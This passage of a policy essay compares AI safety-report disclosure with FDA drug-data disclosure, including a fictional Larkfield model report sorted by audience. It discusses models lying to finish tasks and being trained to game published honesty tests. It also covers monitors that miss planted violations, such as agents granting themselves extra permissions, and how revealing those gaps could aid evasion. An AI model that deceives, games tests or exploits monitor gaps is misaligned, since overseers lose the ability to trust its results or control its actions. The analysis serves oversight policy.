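The lack of data exclusivity for AI matters less than it seems to. Data exclusivity exists because a generic drug maker can get approval using another company's trials. An AI developer can't use a rival's safety tests this way where the law requires no approval, and tests of one company's model don't show that another company's model is safe. The most valuable parts of a frontier model are its weights and training methods, and a safety report can usually describe how the model behaves without revealing either. But if a report does reveal a training method, the developer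 may have nothing except a patent to stop rivals from using it. A disclosure law for AI therefore needs to separate safety results from training methods more carefully than a drug law separates trial results from research ideas.

Cotra wants AI companies to learn from their rivals' published safety evidence. She says they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Everyone is probably safer when an AI company's rivals learn a better way to monitor their models, whereas a drug company loses an advantage when rivals learn from its trials, and patients may or may not gain.

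The company that paid for the method still loses something and might spend less on the next one. Lawmakers could offer it a different reward. Hattingh describes a proposed federal law that would protect developers from some liability if they made a public disclosure. The law would let them redact trade secrets only if the secrets were unrelated to the product's safety.

### Costs that fall on the public

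The claim that disclosure mainly costs companies money is the weakest part of the comparison. A table of side effects from a painkiller trial is of little use to criminals. An AI safety report may contain instructions that bypassed a model's safeguards, or a model's best answers in a weapons test. A developer can usually remove these passages and leave the overall result, but sometimes even the result helps an attacker, since a high score shows which model to misuse.

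Publishing a safety test can also make it unreliable. Suppose a model lies in 10 percent of situations where lying would help it finish a task. A test with 200 such situations would catch about 20 lies. If the developer trains the model on the published test, the model may learn to be honest in those 200 situations but still lie in 10 percent of all others. Repeating the test would then show no lies, though the model would be hardly more honest than before. Drug trials don't have this problem, because publishing a trial protocol doesn't change how the drug affects patients' bodies.

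Keeping the test from the public only partly solves the problem, since the developer also has a copy. Cotra says it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game the tests they report. It would be safer for a regulator or outside evaluator to withhold some test questions from the developer and publish them after replacing them.

Anthropic also said it made its November redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A drug company could hardly argue that patients would suffer if its rivals discovered medicines sooner. In AI the argument is at least coherent, because many researchers think progress is already too fast for safety work to keep up. It is also convenient, since a company would hide the same details to protect its profits. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged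 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and defended them on both grounds. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Outsiders can't tell the two motives apart, but a time limit on secrecy would help. A training technique that would help rivals today may be common knowledge in a year. If the secrecy is about pace, the company should have little objection to releasing the details then. The FDA's drug rules already include a similar limit, but it can last more than a decade, and by then most evidence about an AI model would be of historical interest.

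The public's claim to AI evidence is still no weaker than its claim to drug data. Patients choose to take a drug and can weigh its risks with a doctor, but a catastrophe caused by an AI model could kill people who never used it.

### Evidence that companies don't have to produce

Drug sponsors can't lawfully leave studies out of their applications to avoid publication, but American AI developers have more freedom. California's SB 53, for example, largely lets them decide which tests to run. Outsiders see much of the most revealing evidence only because a company volunteers it. Even during METR's unusually open assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests.

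If a law required an AI developer to publish everything it showed outside reviewers, the developer might admit fewer reviewers, run fewer tests that could embarrass it, or keep less detailed records of those tests. Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be. Developers have their own reasons to test, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. But they could most easily drop tests for dangers that no customer has asked about, and the public may need those tests most.

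Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by first specifying which tests a developer must run and what it must record, then deciding who may see the results. The EU's AI Act already does part of this by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

The point of sale is also a worse time to require safety evidence for AI than for drugs. An unapproved drug does little until someone takes it, and trials limit who does, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model throughout the company. Brinsa writes that one of the most useful facts in METR's November assessment was the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees. A law that requires evidence only when a product goes on sale would not cover this internal use.

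### Proposals for an FDA-like regulator

Requiring approval is one way to guarantee a supply of evidence. *Certified Safe* (2024) compares AI with the drug industry in 1937, when a company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug.

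Under the *Certified Safe* proposal, a developer would need permission before training any model above a large computing threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could deploy the model only after meeting every requirement. This would close much of the information gap between developers and the government, and because oversight would start before training, it would cover models that are never sold. Enforcement would still be difficult, because a company could secretly deploy a model internally.

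Approval alone would not inform the public. *Certified Safe* recommends strong information security at the regulator, partly to protect competition, and its main model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed hundreds of people in 2018 and 2019, a passenger group sued for the technical documents Boeing had given the FAA. The group argued that independent experts needed them to judge whether the plane was safe to fly again, but it lost in the trial court. An AI regulator built on this model could likewise hold excellent safety evidence that nobody outside the agency is allowed to read.

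In a 2024 report on lessons from the FDA, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, put more emphasis on the information the agency generates than on its power to approve drugs. It argued that the FDA's greatest achievement may be making companies produce knowledge about their drugs, which created a field of experts who can evaluate it. The drug cases support the claim that the FDA makes companies produce this knowledge, but they give less support to the idea that it then reaches the public. Researchers had to fight for years to see the reports on Tamiflu.

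Critics say the FDA is a poor model because slow approvals keep useful drugs from patients and discourage innovation. This is a serious objection to making AI developers wait for approval, but not to making them publish evidence, which a law can require without letting anyone block a release. Without an approval requirement, a law would need another way to make developers produce the evidence, such as mandatory tests backed by fines.

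In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell thought that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and many actors are involved in developing and using it. These difficulties also affect disclosure. The molecule described in a trial report stays the same, but a developer may update an AI model after its safety report is written, or another company may modify it. Each safety report would need to identify the version tested, and significant changes would call for a new report.

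#### Morten's gardens

Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski argued for opening the FDA's trial data, and Morten extends the argument to other regulators in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023). He argues that most major federal regulators already have the power to disclose at least some genuine trade secrets. He says that trade secrecy law does not generally forbid the disclosure, though the government might have to pay compensation for a taking.

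His best example involves a manufacturing secret, which even most reformers would keep confidential. In 1941 the FDA found deadly contamination in sulfathiazole, an antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company. Winthrop had placed the tablet machines for two drugs next to each other, so workers could easily mix them up. The FDA announced this to the press and then set manufacturing standards for the whole industry. A dangerous mistake in how a developer trains its models might deserve the same treatment, because other developers could be making it too.

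Morten proposes that regulators keep "gardens" of information, admitting some users on conditions and excluding competitors, rather than publish everything. This suits AI well because some AI evidence needs outside scrutiny but would be dangerous to publish. But his legal argument is about federal agencies, some of which Congress has barred from disclosing trade secrets. It doesn't settle what California's emergency office may do under state law. The American state offices also don't receive the full reports that researchers would want to read, so they couldn't share those reports through a garden.

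### An invented model report, sorted

Suppose a developer, Larkfield, writes a safety report on a new model, L4. The company, model and figures are fictional, but the topics resemble those in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers hidden capabilities, weapons, internal monitoring and the security of model weights. Suppose a regulator receives the whole report and decides who may see each part. It can give vetted researchers access under a data use agreement that bars commercial use and the release of dangerous details but guarantees their right to publish conclusions.

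| Item in the invented report | Who sees it | Reason | Case for a different choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 is below Larkfield's danger threshold for biological weapons, with the threshold's definition | Public | The conclusion means little without the definition | Stricter: a near miss could attract attackers |
| In a virus-planning test, 20 people with L4 completed 9 of 20 steps on average, and 20 without it completed 6 | Public | Readers need the size of the groups and of the difference | Stricter: the score shows how useful L4 is to an attacker |
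| The steps and L4's best answers in that test | Regulator only | They could help someone make a weapon | Looser: a few biosecurity experts could check the scoring in a secure room |
| The 300 scenarios used to test L4's honesty | Vetted researchers, then the public once the test is retired | Developers could train on them | Looser: publish 30 now as a sample |
| Monitoring caught 410 of 500 planted violations | Public | It shows how far to trust the safeguard | Stricter: a low rate could encourage misuse |
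| Descriptions of the 90 violations it missed | Vetted researchers, then the public after a fix | They show which misbehavior escapes notice | Stricter: regulator only, if the fix will take long |
| Of 30 staff surveyed, 24 replied, and 3 thought L4 could replace a junior researcher | Public | The counts reveal no method | Stricter: a small group may be easy to identify |
| L4 speeds up Larkfield's research by 1.6 to 2.3 times | Public, with the underlying measurements for vetted researchers | The range affects how much time society has to prepare | Stricter: it could push rivals to race |
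| The design of the systems that protect L4's weights | Regulator only | It could help thieves | Stricter: inspect it at Larkfield and keep no copy |
| The training method | Regulator only | It is commercially valuable and not needed to judge most results | Looser: reveal the relevant part if it caused a dangerous failure |

The monitoring results show why a headline figure is sometimes not enough. Larkfield's system caught 82 percent of the 500 planted violations. If 100 of them involved an agent giving itself extra permissions, and the system caught only 20 of those, it would have caught 390 of the other 400, or almost 98 percent. The 82 percent figure would then hide that the system missed 80 percent of one kind of violation, perhaps the most dangerous kind.

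The regulator could publish the catch rate for each broad type of violation without explaining how any particular one escaped detection. That would be a reasonable compromise for most types. But for an unfixed weakness as glaring as this one, even naming the type might help someone exploit it, so a short delay would be justified. A future model could also learn about the weakness if developers trained it on the published report. The delay should have a deadline, because otherwise Larkfield could keep the weakness secret by never fixing it.

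Whether to publish the virus-planning result is harder to decide. Publishing it gives attackers a little information, but they could learn much of it by trying the model. Withholding it would leave everyone else with only Larkfield's word that L4 is below the threshold. With 20 people in each group, a specialist might well doubt that the test could detect a dangerous increase, and the public should be able to hear that doubt. If L4 had scored far above the threshold, the case for telling only the regulator until Larkfield had restricted the model would be stronger.

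Larkfield would probably object most to publishing the speed estimate. If it published the range without the measurements, rivals would learn that faster research is possible but not how to achieve it. Vetted researchers could check the calculation, as METR did at Anthropic. They should be free to publish a different estimate and to say which parts of the evidence they could not describe.

Such access already exists on a small scale. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks in March 2026, it received a version with five passages that the public one lacked. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October. But a company that grants access voluntarily can choose its reviewers and withdraw the access.

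If Larkfield sorted its own report, it could put both the missed violations and the speed estimate in the most restricted group and cite public safety as the reason. A regulator would have less reason to do that, but it would need staff who could distinguish dangerous details from embarrassing ones. The FDA has far more experience with drugs than any agency has with frontier AI, yet it accepted most of Sarepta's redactions on the company's word.
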